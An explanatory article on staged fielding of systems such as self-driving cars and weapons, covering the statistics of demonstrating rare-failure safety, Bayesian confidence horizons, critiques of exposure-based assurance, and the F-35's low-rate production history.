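# Staged fielding of AI systems through limited deployment

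## What staged fielding is, and why testing alone is not enough

Staged fielding means putting a system into real use with limits on its numbers, places, users or functions, and widening that use as evidence accumulates. "Fielding" is a military word for handing equipment to the units that will operate it, but staged fielding is also common outside the armed forces. Robotaxi companies start with a few cars in one district, software companies send an update to a small share of machines before the rest, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have given some models to a small group of users before the public. Each period of use under set limits is a stage, and each stage ends with a gate, which is the decision to widen the use, hold it where it is, or withdraw the system.

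Suppose a supermarket chain with 400 shops wants to replace the software in its self-checkout tills. It could limit the number of units by converting one till per shop, or the users by letting only its own staff pay at the new tills. It could limit the places by starting in five shops, or the functions by accepting only barcoded goods and sending loose fruit and alcohol to a cashier. Say it chooses five shops for one month. The exposure is the amount of use in which a failure could occur, here the number of baskets that pass through the new tills. An error count means little without it, because three wrong bills are a poor record over a hundred baskets but a good one over a million. (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who work at the robotaxi company Waymo, point out that the crash reports American regulators publish on automated cars lack exposure measures such as miles travelled.) The operational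 profile is the mix of situations the tills meet and the frequency of each. Five small-town shops in a quiet January have few of the gift cards, coupons and queues of a city shop in December. At the end of the month the managers hold their gate, where they decide whether to continue. If the tills have been charging people twice, the chain carries out a rollback by reinstalling the old software overnight.

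Organisations stage a release for different reasons. A limited stage can gather evidence about how the system behaves in real use. It can cap the harm done while that evidence comes in, because five shops can overcharge only their own customers. It can also give other people time to prepare, as when a chain warns its suppliers and its customer helpline months before the change reaches them. These purposes can conflict. Gathering evidence requires a lot of exposure and a varied operational profile, whereas capping harm requires little exposure in easy conditions. A chain that tries its tills only in quiet shops protects its customers but learns almost nothing about how the tills will handle the December rush. Time to prepare depends on the calendar and on who hears about the trial, so a secret pilot may teach the operator a lot but give outsiders no time. *Bootstrapping confidence in future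 safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) gives the practice a mathematical form that weighs the evidence from safe operation against the risk of further operation, but does not include preparation by outsiders.

### What a clean record shows

Testing a system until it is known to be safe, and only then releasing it, works well enough for frequent failures but not for rare ones, and a few lines of arithmetic show why.

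Suppose a system fails with the same unknown probability p on every trial, independently of the other trials. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. After a clean run of that length, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which so clean a run would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So np ≈ 3, and

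p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting series of operations with no complications, and said it works well for n above 30. In the supermarket, 30,000 correct bills in a row put the upper bound on the error rate at 1 in 10,000. If the whole chain serves two million baskets a day, up to 200 bills a day could still be wrong.

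*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that the 95% means a system worse than the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test without a failure. It does not mean that the system has a 95% probability of being safe, a claim that would also depend on what one believed before the test.

The best-known application is to automated cars. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock asked how far automated cars would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. American roads had 32,719 deaths in 2013, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, the required distance is three divided by that rate, or about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour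 would need 12.5 years to cover it. Google's test fleet, then 55 cars, drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode from 2009 to 2015 with no deaths. By the same rule, that record excluded only death rates more than about 210 times the human rate.

A lower standard of proof does not help much either. At 50% confidence, which the car industry sometimes accepts for components, the required distance is still about 64 million miles.

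Even 275 million miles is enough only if nobody dies. Over that distance, a car twice as safe as the average human driver would on average be involved in one and a half deaths, so it would have about a 78% chance of being involved in at least one and failing the test. A demanding zero-failure test therefore rejects most good candidates along with the bad. Kalra and Paddock found that allowing for some deaths requires longer distances. Measuring a death rate near the human one to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars. Showing that a car 20% safer than human drivers is in fact safer, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, would take 11 billion miles.

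The same report finds that milder harms take less driving to assess. Drivers report 77 injuries and 190 crashes per 100 million miles, and showing that a system matches those rates takes only 3.9 million and 1.6 million failure-free miles, respectively. A modest pilot can therefore provide useful evidence about crashes and even injuries, but not about deaths. Any given stage shows less about rarer harms, which tend to be more serious.

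### The infeasibility results of 1993

Civil aviation faced this problem before the car industry did, and with a much stricter target of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, defended this figure, though it looks absurd at first sight. Over the 30-year working life of a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, a system that just meets the target still has about a one in ten chance of causing at least one catastrophe, and each aircraft carries many such systems. Bishop and colleagues noted in 2022 that the target remains in the American and European rules.

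Littlewood and Strigini denied that anyone could show in advance that complex software meets it. They imagined an observer who starts with no opinion about a system and watches it run for t hours without failure. They argued that this observer should give only even odds that it will run for another t hours without failure. To give even odds of a billion failure-free hours, the observer must therefore have already watched a billion, which would take about 114,000 years.

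Butler and Finelli, at NASA, reached the same conclusion in the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They took a system allowed one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, ten times stricter than the aviation figure, and calculated the average time until its first failure in testing. With one unit on test, it is 1,141,550 years. With 10,000 units it is 114 years, and they noted that the cost of such equipment rarely allows more than ten. At aviation's own target, 10,000 units would still need to run continuously for about 11 years, and systems get that much exposure only in service.

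Fixing faults as they appear improves the system during the test, but Butler and Finelli found that reaching the required failure rate this way would still take far too long. They used data from an earlier experiment in which researchers removed bugs one at a time from six programs and recorded how the failure rate fell. Extending the trend for one program, they estimated that researchers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required rate, and that finding the last one alone would take 340,000 years. Across the six programs, this figure ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

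Littlewood and Strigini explained that these returns diminish because the faults that cause frequent failures are found and fixed first, leaving those that rarely cause any. They cited data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each produced an error roughly once in 5,000 years of running. A trial on 100 machines for a month has about one chance in 600 of encountering a particular fault of this kind, while 100,000 machines in ordinary use would encounter it about 20 times a year. So a trial can easily miss a fault that will cause regular, possibly serious, problems after release.

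Other engineers get around the problem by overloading a product in the laboratory and then trusting it under ordinary loads. This does not work for software, which fails on particular, unobvious combinations of events rather than under a single stress that a tester could increase. A good development process is also evidence of reliability, but weaker evidence than its advocates suppose. If a method has produced a sufficiently reliable system in each of n projects, and nothing was known about the method beforehand, the expected chance of success on the next project is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight successes in eight projects, there is still a one in ten chance that the next system will not be reliable enough, which is far higher than one in a billion.

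Littlewood and Strigini returned to their argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and conceded that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible. Such tests still leave doubt about whether the simulation resembles real use and whether the program that marks the answers can be trusted. They also corrected readers who thought they had set a fixed numerical limit on what anyone can demonstrate. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and how much testing someone will pay for. Machine learning has, if anything, made the problem worse. Zhao and colleagues observe that it rules out most of the established ways of verifying software, so more depends on the system's record in operation.

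That record also applies only to the conditions that produced it, because all these calculations assume that the system and its operational profile stay the same. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to use a record from one environment to predict reliability in another. Lengthening a test does not by itself solve this problem.

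### The circle, and the attempt to break it

Wide use of a system ought to wait for strong evidence that the system rarely causes grave harm, but that evidence comes only from wide use.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*, an account of later work by Kalra and David Groves, reports that introducing automated cars when they are just slightly better than human drivers, instead of nearly perfect, could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years. This is a serious argument against waiting, but it depends on knowing that the cars are slightly better, and confirming such a small advantage takes billions of miles of driving.

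Western aviation regulators avoid this circle. According to Bishop and colleagues, they require no statistical demonstration for design faults and instead accept proof that the developer followed high-quality practices. In the early 1990s, British nuclear guidance forbade anyone to assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, so the rest of the plant had to provide the remaining safety. The aviation approach depends on a settled body of good practice, and the nuclear approach depends on independent safeguards around the software. A new kind of system may lack these.

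Staged fielding tries to break the circle by keeping exposure small while little is known about the system. The expected number of failures in a stage is the failure rate multiplied by the exposure, and the operator can choose the exposure even when nobody knows the rate. A self-driving car ten times as deadly as the average human driver would cause about 0.1 deaths on average over a pilot of a million miles, but more than 300,000 over the nearly three trillion miles that Americans drive each year. The pilot would limit the harm from such a car, but it would also have about a 90% chance of ending without a death, and so of looking like a success. Its main benefit is therefore the limit on harm, since it provides little evidence about whether the car is safe. That evidence becomes substantial only as exposure without failures builds up over many stages.

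This changes what has to be shown at each gate. In *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs*, Strigini proposes asking how confident one can be of getting through a reasonable period of future operation, instead of demanding proof of a minute failure rate for all time. The confidence horizon is the amount of future operation that a clean record supports at a chosen level of confidence. Kalra and Paddock had earlier reached a similar view by considering policy. They thought pilot studies, with liability shared among developers, insurers, government and consumers, might be an essential step before widespread use, and they wanted regulators to plan from the start to revise their rules as results came in.

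Staged fielding assumes that a failure in one stage stays within it and that a rollback can undo the decision to proceed, but a rollback cannot undo irreversible harms. It also means that people are exposed to a system before anyone has shown that it meets the standard set for it. Littlewood and Strigini accepted in 2011 that a society might set less stringent requirements for some systems early in their operational life. They held that this decision properly depends on what risk is socially and politically acceptable, and that technical evidence should not be stretched to disguise this.

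## How much confidence accident-free operation earns

A company that has run five driverless trucks for a year without an accident and wants to run more must decide how many more that record justifies, and for how long. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) give a formula for this decision in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*. In what they call confidence bootstrapping, some initial confidence in a system justifies a little operation, and if that goes well, confidence rises and justifies more. This outline doesn't specify how fast confidence should rise, and they consider intuition notoriously unreliable on that point.

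### The chance of a safe future, given a clean past

The model treats operation as a series of demands, such as trips or miles, each with the same unknown probability q of a mishap. A mishap here means an accident caused by the design of the self-driving system, rather than by something like a burst tyre or a reckless driver in another car. Before the system goes into use, an assessor estimates the probability, Pp, that it has no dangerous fault. If that is true, q is zero and the system will never cause a mishap; otherwise, q could be anything above zero.

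Let S(T) be the probability that a faulty system gets through T demands without a mishap, taken as an average over the values q might have. The chance of getting through Tfut future demands is then

R(Tfut) = Pp + (1 − Pp) × S(Tfut)

which can never fall below Pp. Once the system has completed Tpast demands without a mishap, Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, divides the chance of surviving both periods by the chance of surviving the first:

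R(Tfut | Tpast) = [Pp + (1 − Pp) × S(Tpast + Tfut)] / [Pp + (1 − Pp) × S(Tpast)]

Calculating S requires a probability for every possible value of q, and nobody has good grounds for choosing those probabilities. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), who introduced the model in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, note that people judge probabilities well when they predict often and soon learn whether they were right, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. A specialist in critical software knows comparatively few products and seldom learns their true failure rates. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor therefore states only Pp, and the calculation uses whichever distribution of q consistent with Pp gives the most pessimistic prediction.

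The worst distribution puts all of the remaining probability, 1 − Pp, on one failure rate. An assessor might instead spread this probability over many rates, some high and some very low, that give a faulty system an average 69% chance of getting through the past period. Replacing the spread with the single rate that gives the same 69% leaves the bottom of the fraction unchanged but makes the top smaller, because the spread included some faulty systems that hardly ever fail, which raised the average chance of getting through both periods.

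Call a faulty system's chance of getting through the past period x, and let k be Tfut divided by Tpast. The formula becomes

R = [Pp + (1 − Pp) × xᵏ⁺¹] / [Pp + (1 − Pp) × x]

and it remains to find the x that makes R smallest. It lies at neither extreme. A very dangerous system would almost certainly have failed already, so the clean record nearly rules it out, while a faulty system that almost never fails would probably get through the future as well. For Pp = 0.9 and a future five times as long as the past, the worst x is about 0.69. The clean record then raises the probability that the system is free of faults from 0.9 to 0.929. A faulty system has a chance of 0.69⁵, or about 0.16, of getting through the future period, and adding the two possibilities gives 0.929 + 0.071 × 0.16 ≈ 0.94. The fault that matters most here is one that causes a mishap about once in 2.7 times the distance already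 driven, which is rare enough to have stayed hidden and common enough to appear soon.

An assessor who guesses at a cautious distribution instead of deriving the worst one can badly underestimate the risk. Suppose the assessor assumes that a faulty system is equally likely to have any failure rate between 0 and 1. Such a system would fail half its demands on average and would probably fail almost at once, so a short clean run makes the assessor far too confident. After 1,000 clean demands, with Pp = 0.9, this assumption puts the risk of a mishap in the next 5,000 at about 0.01%, against 6% in the worst case. Zhao and colleagues show that the worst distribution also depends on the question. The distribution that is worst for judging whether the failure rate is below a given bound, for example, gives over-optimistic estimates of the expected failure rate.

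The same method changes the mileage needed to show that automated cars are no deadlier than human drivers, which is 275 million miles without a death under the rule of three. Zhao and colleagues supposed that a developer was already 90% confident, before any road testing, that its cars were a hundred times safer than human drivers. That developer would need only 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that its cars were at least as safe as human drivers. Confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, and 95% means 19 to 1, so the odds need to rise only slightly more than twofold. A developer that started with 10% confidence in the same goal would need 476 million miles, well over the 275 million. The reduction comes entirely from the developer's prior confidence, and if that confidence is mistaken, the 69 million miles do not support the conclusion.

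### The confidence horizon of a growing fleet

Once a regulator has chosen a required level of confidence and accepted a value of Pp, the formula fixes the largest k that meets the requirement. The confidence horizon is then k × Tpast. Bishop and colleagues calculated the prior confidence that various horizons require:

| Horizon as a multiple of past operation (k) | Pp needed for 90% confidence | Pp needed for 95% | Pp needed for 99% | Same horizon as a multiple of elapsed time, if the fleet grows steadily |
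|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26% | 50% | 86% | 0.10 |
| 1 | 67% | 82% | 96% | 0.41 |
| 3 | 80% | 90% | 98% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 84% | 92% | 98% | 1.45 |
| 10 | 86% | 93% | 99% | 2.32 |
| 100 | 89% | 95% | 99% | 9.05 |

After a period of accident-free operation, an assessor who started out 82% sure that the system has no dangerous fault can be 95% confident of no accidents over an equally long future period. For a future period a hundred times as long, the assessor must start out about 95% sure, so the clean record adds almost nothing. Past operation therefore adds useful confidence mainly over short periods. A staged release needs confidence only over short periods, because each stage adds to the record before the next gate.

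With a fleet of constant size, operation and calendar time run in step. If k = 5, two clean months justify the other ten months of a one-year pilot, and five clean years justify the remaining 25 years of a 30-year working life. A growing fleet uses up its horizon faster, because more vehicles share the same allowance of future operation. Suppose vehicles enter service at a constant rate r. After time t there are rt of them, and their combined operation so far is rt²/2. The horizon ends when the total reaches k + 1 times that amount. Since the total grows with the square of time, this happens at √(k+1) × t, so the time left is

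(√(k+1) − 1) × t

For k = 5 this is about 1.45t, so one accident-free year of steady growth justifies roughly another year and a half. The production rate doesn't matter as long as it stays constant.

The horizon shrinks when production speeds up. After five clean years of steady growth with k = 5, it is 7.2 years. If the manufacturer then opens a second, identical production line, it falls to 5.8 years. If production quadruples, it falls to 4.5 years and takes until year eight to recover. Moving from a pilot to series production shortens it even more. In another of the paper's examples, five vehicles run for 24 months without a mishap, for a total of 120 vehicle-months. With k = 5, this supports 600 more vehicle-months, which would last the same five vehicles ten years. If ten new vehicles join them each month, it lasts about ten months. Starting at three a month and waiting a year before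 going to ten keeps the horizon from dropping below 15.4 months. A gate can therefore limit how fast a fleet grows as well as decide whether it may grow. *New systems, inevitable doubt, actual risk*, a set of slides by Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2023), includes a similar rule that the amount of operation the evidence supports should stay ahead of the amount already observed.

The most detailed example concerns a consumer car at the start of its tests on public roads. From simulation, laboratory work and closed tracks, the developer has 80% confidence that the car causes no more than one accident in 100 million kilometres, and it wants a 90% chance of getting through the next period without a mishap. The table gives k = 3. One car drives for a month, which supports three more vehicle-months, so three cars drive in the second month. The total is now four vehicle-months, which supports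 twelve more, and the developer runs nine cars in the third month. After 13 clean vehicle-months the horizon is 39, and if the fleet stays at nine cars it lasts 4.3 months. (One accident in 100 million kilometres is not zero, but at 10,000 kilometres per car per month it adds only about 1% to the risk over the first 100 vehicle-months, so the authors treat it as zero for this early period.)

In the first month, however, there is no past operation to draw on. The only guarantee is Pp, so the risk could be as high as 20% if a faulty car would fail quickly. The total risk over all the early stages cannot be much higher, since a car without faults never causes a mishap. Staging spreads the possible discovery of a fault over several months, with few cars on the road at first, but it does not reduce the 20%.

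### What has to stay the same

Like the older calculations, the model assumes that neither the system nor its operational profile changes. The second assumption is hardest to meet in the earliest stages, when the operator most needs guidance, because a single test car cannot sample all the regions where the eventual fleet will drive.

The value of Pp must also come from outside the trial. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest two sources: the record of similar products that the same organisation built in the same way, and the known success rate of the checks that the product has passed. Neither is secure, because an earlier product may have had faults that long use never revealed. They concede that such data are not widely available and that for now the method may mainly suit organisations with good internal records. Expensive development doesn't guarantee a fault-free product either. Bishop and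 colleagues recall that the early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket.

These conditions are much easier to meet for vehicles that do limited, well-understood jobs in protected surroundings than for consumer cars. Bishop and colleagues give the examples of a self-moving crane in a factory, a heavy truck in an open mine and a driverless metro train. In a mine, the hazards are few and the tasks repeat. A simple safety monitor that brakes for obstacles could plausibly be free of dangerous faults, and operators traditionally avoid changing safety-critical functions once they work. The authors think the model could probably cover the whole working life of such a vehicle. A consumer car has to handle traffic too varied for simple rules and still arrive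 in reasonable time, while its manufacturer keeps upgrading it. For consumer cars, the authors claim only that the model gives assurance over a short early period.

One reason for this limit is that nobody can credibly assign a substantial probability to a consumer car having no dangerous faults. The assessor can say instead that q is probably below some small bound, but the worst-case method then treats q as equal to that bound. With a bound of one in a thousand, even a billion failure-free demands would not justify a lower figure. Only another kind of evidence, such as more simulation or proofs about particular functions, could lower the bound.

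A large fleet will have accidents even if it is as safe as intended. A car that meets a target of one serious accident in 100 million kilometres has about a 10% chance of one within the first 10 million and a 50% chance within 70 million. In the model, a single accident reduces the probability that the system is fault-free to zero and destroys all the confidence built up so far. Strigini and Povyakalo defend this as a strength, since the normal response to such an accident is to take the product out of service and find the fault. That is reasonable after the first 100,000 kilometres, but after 50 million it would mean withdrawing many cars that are as safe as intended. Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that their method is inadequate for the long period after the first accident, before there are enough accidents for ordinary statistics.

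A system's driving record can still count after the system is changed. If an assessor is certain that the new version is no worse than the old, the old version's miles count in full. Zhao and colleagues calculated how many more miles are needed when the assessor has some doubt. They took an old version with 69 million miles and no deaths, just enough to reach 95% confidence in the example above. If the assessor is 99% sure that the new version is no worse, it needs about 19 million further miles without a death. The 100-car fleet in RAND's calculation would take more than ten months to drive them, which is hard to reconcile with frequent updates. If the assessor is only 80% sure, the new version needs about 170 million miles, far more than the old version did, because the assessor began with a strong belief that the old version was safe and has only a weaker belief that the new one is no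 worse. The same arithmetic applies to moving an unchanged car to a new city.

Past a certain point, a longer accident-free record with the old version increases the miles that the new version needs, because such a record fits best with the possibility that the old version was nearly perfect and the new one is not.

### Koopman's objection

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, rejected this kind of argument in a talk, *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022). He holds that bootstrapping from exposure alone puts road users at undue risk, and that the same is true of "probably perfect" arguments, which start from something like Pp, and of phased deployment of software updates. In the accompanying slides, *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), he concludes that "safety testing" without a human driver in the car is unsafe and that bootstrapping will not fix this.

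Koopman proposes bootstrapping on the safety case as a potentially better alternative. *Quick Look At Redefining Safety* (Koopman, 2025) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for one particular use in one particular setting. Suppose a car's safety case depends on the car detecting pedestrians in the dark from 50 metres away. A million accident-free miles in daylight would extend a confidence horizon but would not support that claim. One late detection at night would count against the claim, even if nobody was hurt.

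Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, accept that developers will have to decide whether to release a car before they have firm proof that it is safe. They imagine a generous programme of 10 billion simulated miles, built on 100 million miles of recorded driving and checked against 10 million miles of road tests. If there were 50 kinds of event that each occurred once in 100 million miles, the recordings would on average miss about 18 of them, and a car in service would meet one of those 18 roughly every five million miles. So a developer can honestly expect its car to be safe and still have far too little evidence to be sure.

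Koopman and Wagner propose basing the decision to deploy on as much validation as is practicable, rigorous engineering, feedback from operation and a strong safety culture. The developer needs less confidence on the first day than traditional safety engineering demands, but has a stricter duty to monitor operation. It must track near misses and other warning signs tied to the claims in its safety case, and correct their causes without waiting for crashes to accumulate. Koopman and Wagner explicitly reject setting low initial standards on the ground that later updates will fix the bugs. They allow small pilots if the developer has reason to expect the car to be safe enough at that scale. They admit that the risk may prove higher than anyone wanted, so this approach also exposes road users to risk. Unlike counting accident-free miles, it can detect trouble before an accident, but it has no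 formula for how quickly to expand and depends heavily on the developer's honesty.

The 2022 model supports Koopman's point about exposure alone. If Pp is zero, the worst-case chance of a safe future shrinks to xᵏ, which is arbitrarily close to zero for a bad enough failure rate, so no number of clean miles earns any guaranteed confidence. The model only partly answers the complaint about "probably perfect" arguments. It makes the risk explicit and lets a regulator cap it by limiting the fleet, but it cannot justify the value of Pp, which Bishop and colleagues call a separate problem, or show that a 10% chance of an accident in a test period is fair to other road users. A good safety case is the natural place to argue for both. Bishop and colleagues, who thank Koopman for comments on earlier versions, present their formula as part of a safety argument that developers update from operation.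 They would also like to count near-accidents as mishaps, though in practice the logs may contain only serious accidents. The two approaches are therefore more compatible than the talk suggests, but the objection still applies to any developer that treats a clean pilot as a substitute for the safety argument.

In later work, the same three researchers concede more of Koopman's point about early risk. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2025), in *Doubt in Safety Claims is Inevitable*, argue that the risk one can reasonably claim in early operation is much higher than the figure regulators formally accept, because the accepted argument may be wrong, as it was for the Boeing 737 MAX. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, gives a numerical example. If 90% of newly certified airliner types have an accident probability of at most one in ten million per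 flight, and the other 10% have a probability of one in a hundred, a passenger on a new type faces a risk of up to about one in a thousand.

Safe operation lowers this figure gradually, but a backup argument can lower it from the first day, before the system has built up a clean record. Suppose the developer can also show that the probability is at most one in ten thousand even if its main argument fails. The passenger's risk then drops to about one in a hundred thousand. Koopman asks for this kind of evidence.

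### Failure records that leave out the type of failure

Even a cautious calculation can mislead if the failure records lack detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that repeatedly decides whether to let a self-driving car continue or to intervene. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger, but many logs don't record which kind of failure happened. Combining the two kinds and applying conservative Bayesian inference to the total may seem safe to an assessor, but it can mislead.

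Ignoring the difference between the two types of failure does no harm until a failure occurs. Salako and Muhammad compared assessors who tracked the types with assessors who did not, all of them 90% confident beforehand that the monitor met its target. Both groups needed exactly the same number of failure-free decisions to reach 95% confidence in a given bound. But if one failure follows about 900 billion failure-free decisions, an assessor who knows its type needs roughly ten trillion more to regain the lost confidence, while an assessor who doesn't needs about a thousandth as many. If the evidence sets no lower limit on the probability of each type of failure, the assessor who knows the type can never regain that confidence, however long the monitor then runs without failing.

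The type of failure matters because a reliable monitor might make nearly all its errors in one direction. An assessor who knows that the failure was a missed danger has to consider that a good monitor might almost never miss one, which would make the failure strong evidence that this monitor is not good. Counting all failures together hides that possibility. The guarantee of conservatism doesn't protect against this, because it covers only the evidence and statistical model the assessor used. Where the types are unknown, Salako and Muhammad recommend repeating the calculation for every way the failures could divide between the types and keeping the lowest result. Two failures require three calculations, and the lowest result may be no confidence at all. It is better to log the type from the first stage, because a log without it seems adequate until the first failure, when the missing detail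 may be impossible to recover.

They also tested the assumption that each decision is independent of the one before. In real driving, a monitor may run for a long time in easy conditions. When they allowed for some doubt about independence, the guaranteed confidence first rose with the number of clean decisions, then fell, eventually towards zero. It fell because a very long clean run could also come from an unreliable monitor during a long stretch of easy driving.

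## Small production lots and initial operating capability in the US military

American law has required a form of staged fielding for major weapons since 1989. A manufacturer may build a new weapon in small lots while testing continues, but the Pentagon may not approve full production until military crews have tried the weapon in realistic conditions. An official chooses the size of those lots, usually years before the trials, whereas the confidence horizon would use a formula to tie it to the evidence. A separate decision determines when troops may start using the weapon.

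### From the first tests to full production

A major weapon programme enters full development at a decision called Milestone B. The official who decides, called the milestone decision authority, is usually the senior acquisition official of the Army, Navy or Air Force, though the Secretary of Defense can appoint someone else. These roles are changing, and Aerospace America's *An AIAA Perspective on the FY26 National Defense Authorization Act* describes new "portfolio acquisition executives" with broad power to terminate programmes. During developmental testing, engineers check the weapon against its specifications. For a fighter, they test how it handles at high speed and altitude, whether its software keeps running and how accurately it delivers its weapons.

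At Milestone C, the authority approves the start of production in small lots, known as low-rate initial production. *Title 10* of the U.S. Code, which governs the armed forces, defines this as the minimum quantity needed to supply units for operational tests, establish a production base and increase output in an orderly way towards the full rate. Only the first purpose concerns evidence. The other two favour larger lots, because a factory that makes four aircraft a year cannot suddenly make 150.

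The official who approves Milestone B also sets the low-rate production quantity. If that quantity exceeds 10% of the planned total, the Secretary of Defense must give Congress the reasons. The 10% figure does not cap the quantity, so the Army could order 400 of a planned 1,000 trucks before operational testing if the Secretary explained why.

In operational testing, ordinary military crews use production-standard weapons. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, a Pentagon official independent of the programme, oversees the testing. Under the U.S. Code, the Director must approve the test plan in writing before a major programme's tests begin, and decides how many units the testers need. The contractor's employees may not take part, except in jobs they would also do in combat. A study based only on simulation, computer modelling or design documents does not count as an operational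 test. After testing, the Director reports on whether it was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The Pentagon cannot make its final decision to go beyond low-rate production until the congressional defence committees have this report.

The law requires a finished test and a delivered report, but the report does not have to be favourable. The Director controls the quality of the evidence, but the milestone decision authority makes the decision.

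The law also does not make troops wait for the full-rate production decision before using a weapon. If the Pentagon decides to put a weapon into operational use earlier, the Director must report as soon as practicable afterwards. Production and use therefore depend on separate decisions. For use, the decision is the declaration of initial operating capability (IOC), which the service that will operate the weapon makes for itself. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, explains in *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2023) that a service generally reaches IOC when some of the units due to receive a system have it and can use and maintain it. Full operating capability follows when all of those units can.

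A declaration of initial operating capability certifies that a first unit has the equipment, trained people and spare parts to carry out certain missions. It does not certify that operational testing is complete, that the weapon meets all its requirements, or that its failure rate is below a given level. A squadron can be ready to fly an aircraft with serious known faults if the service has accepted them.

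### The F-35, where small lots stopped being small

The F-35 is a stealth fighter that Lockheed Martin builds in three versions, one each for the Air Force, the Marine Corps and the Navy, and for allied countries. GAO has reviewed the programme every year since 2001. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2016) traces much of the programme's trouble to the original plan, under which the Pentagon began without adequate knowledge of the critical technologies and meant to develop, test and build the aircraft at the same time, an overlap engineers call concurrency.

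The 2001 plan scheduled full-rate production of the F-35 for 2012, but the decision to approve it came in March 2024. The last cause of delay was a simulator that testers needed to confront the aircraft with combinations of modern enemy defences they could not reproduce on a real range. Building it took years longer than planned, and the final 64 trials took place only in September 2023. The programme did not wait for these trials before increasing production, and by 2023 it was buying more than 125 aircraft a year, which GAO described as essentially the full rate.

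| Date | F-35s delivered to all customers | State of testing |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2015 | 154 since 2011 | About 20% of developmental flight testing still to do |
| Early 2018 | 266 | Developmental testing nearly finished, operational testing not formally begun |
| May 2023 | More than 900 | Final operational trials waiting for the simulator |
| Spring 2024 | More than 990 | Operational testing complete, full-rate production approved |

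American purchases alone passed the 10% threshold long before the tests ended. Orders through 2016 came to 285 aircraft, about 12% of the 2,457 then planned.

The Marine Corps declared IOC in July 2015, the Air Force in August 2016 and the Navy in February 2019. The first two declarations came before formal operational testing had begun, and the Marines' came almost nine years before the full-rate decision. The Marines declared IOC with an interim version of the combat software because much of the testing of the final version had yet to be done.

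Building aircraft before testing is complete means refitting them when the tests reveal faults. By 2016 the F-35 programme had identified $1.4 billion of such work and expected another $369 million for faults it had yet to discover. Together these came to about $6 million for each of 285 aircraft, and 3% of the $56.1 billion spent on buying them. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* report for 2018 still gave $1.4 billion as the estimated cost of fixing aircraft already in service.

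The refit bill understates the cost of concurrency because it includes only the faults that someone decided to fix. In 2008 Lockheed Martin discovered that the F-35's cooling system would need more air from the engine than expected, and in 2013 it asked for a change to the engine. Officials decided it was too late, because the engine had already been through design and verification, and accepted faster wear instead. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2024) puts the cost of that wear at $38 billion over the life of the fleet, more than 20 times the expected refit bill. Smaller lots might not have prevented this, but the case shows that a programme can lose the ability to correct a fault long before its last gate.

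Small production lots helped when they were actually small. In 2015, a test airframe of the Navy's version of the F-35 developed cracks in its wing structure. GAO expected little effect on aircraft in service, partly because Lockheed Martin had delivered few of that version. In December 2022, a Marine version crashed, and investigators found that vibration in an engine fuel tube had contributed. By then, the worldwide fleet had about 900 aircraft. Officials stopped accepting engines until mid-February 2023 and aircraft until March while they looked for the cause and a remedy.

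The programme also had 966 open deficiencies in January 2018, of which 111 could jeopardise safety, security or another critical requirement. Officials planned to leave at least 25 of those 111 unresolved until after the full-rate production decision. Pentagon policy required programmes to resolve critical deficiencies before that decision, but allowed the milestone decision authority to make exceptions. Officials had also removed about 2,500 developmental test points as redundant. The test office warned that this made later surprises more likely, but it had no power to block the cuts.

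The officials argued that the aircraft had met its minimum requirements and that it was reasonable to keep fixing it during production. This argument has some force, since old fighters also wear out while their replacements are delayed, but it would have been stronger if the full-rate decision had still been open. Once the American services and their allies have 990 aircraft, withdrawal is hardly practical, and holding production at a "low" rate of 125 a year changes very little.

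William LaPlante, then the under secretary for acquisition, approved full-rate production of the F-35 on 12 March 2024. The U.S. Department of Defense's *F-35 Program Achieves Milestone C and Full-Rate Production* (2024) lists the test office's report among the evidence he considered. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued in *F-35 Testing Report Reveals Problems with Production Decisions* that the episode showed current law gives Congress too little oversight of such decisions. By law, the defence committees receive the test office's report, but because it is classified, most outsiders cannot judge whether the evidence supported the approval.

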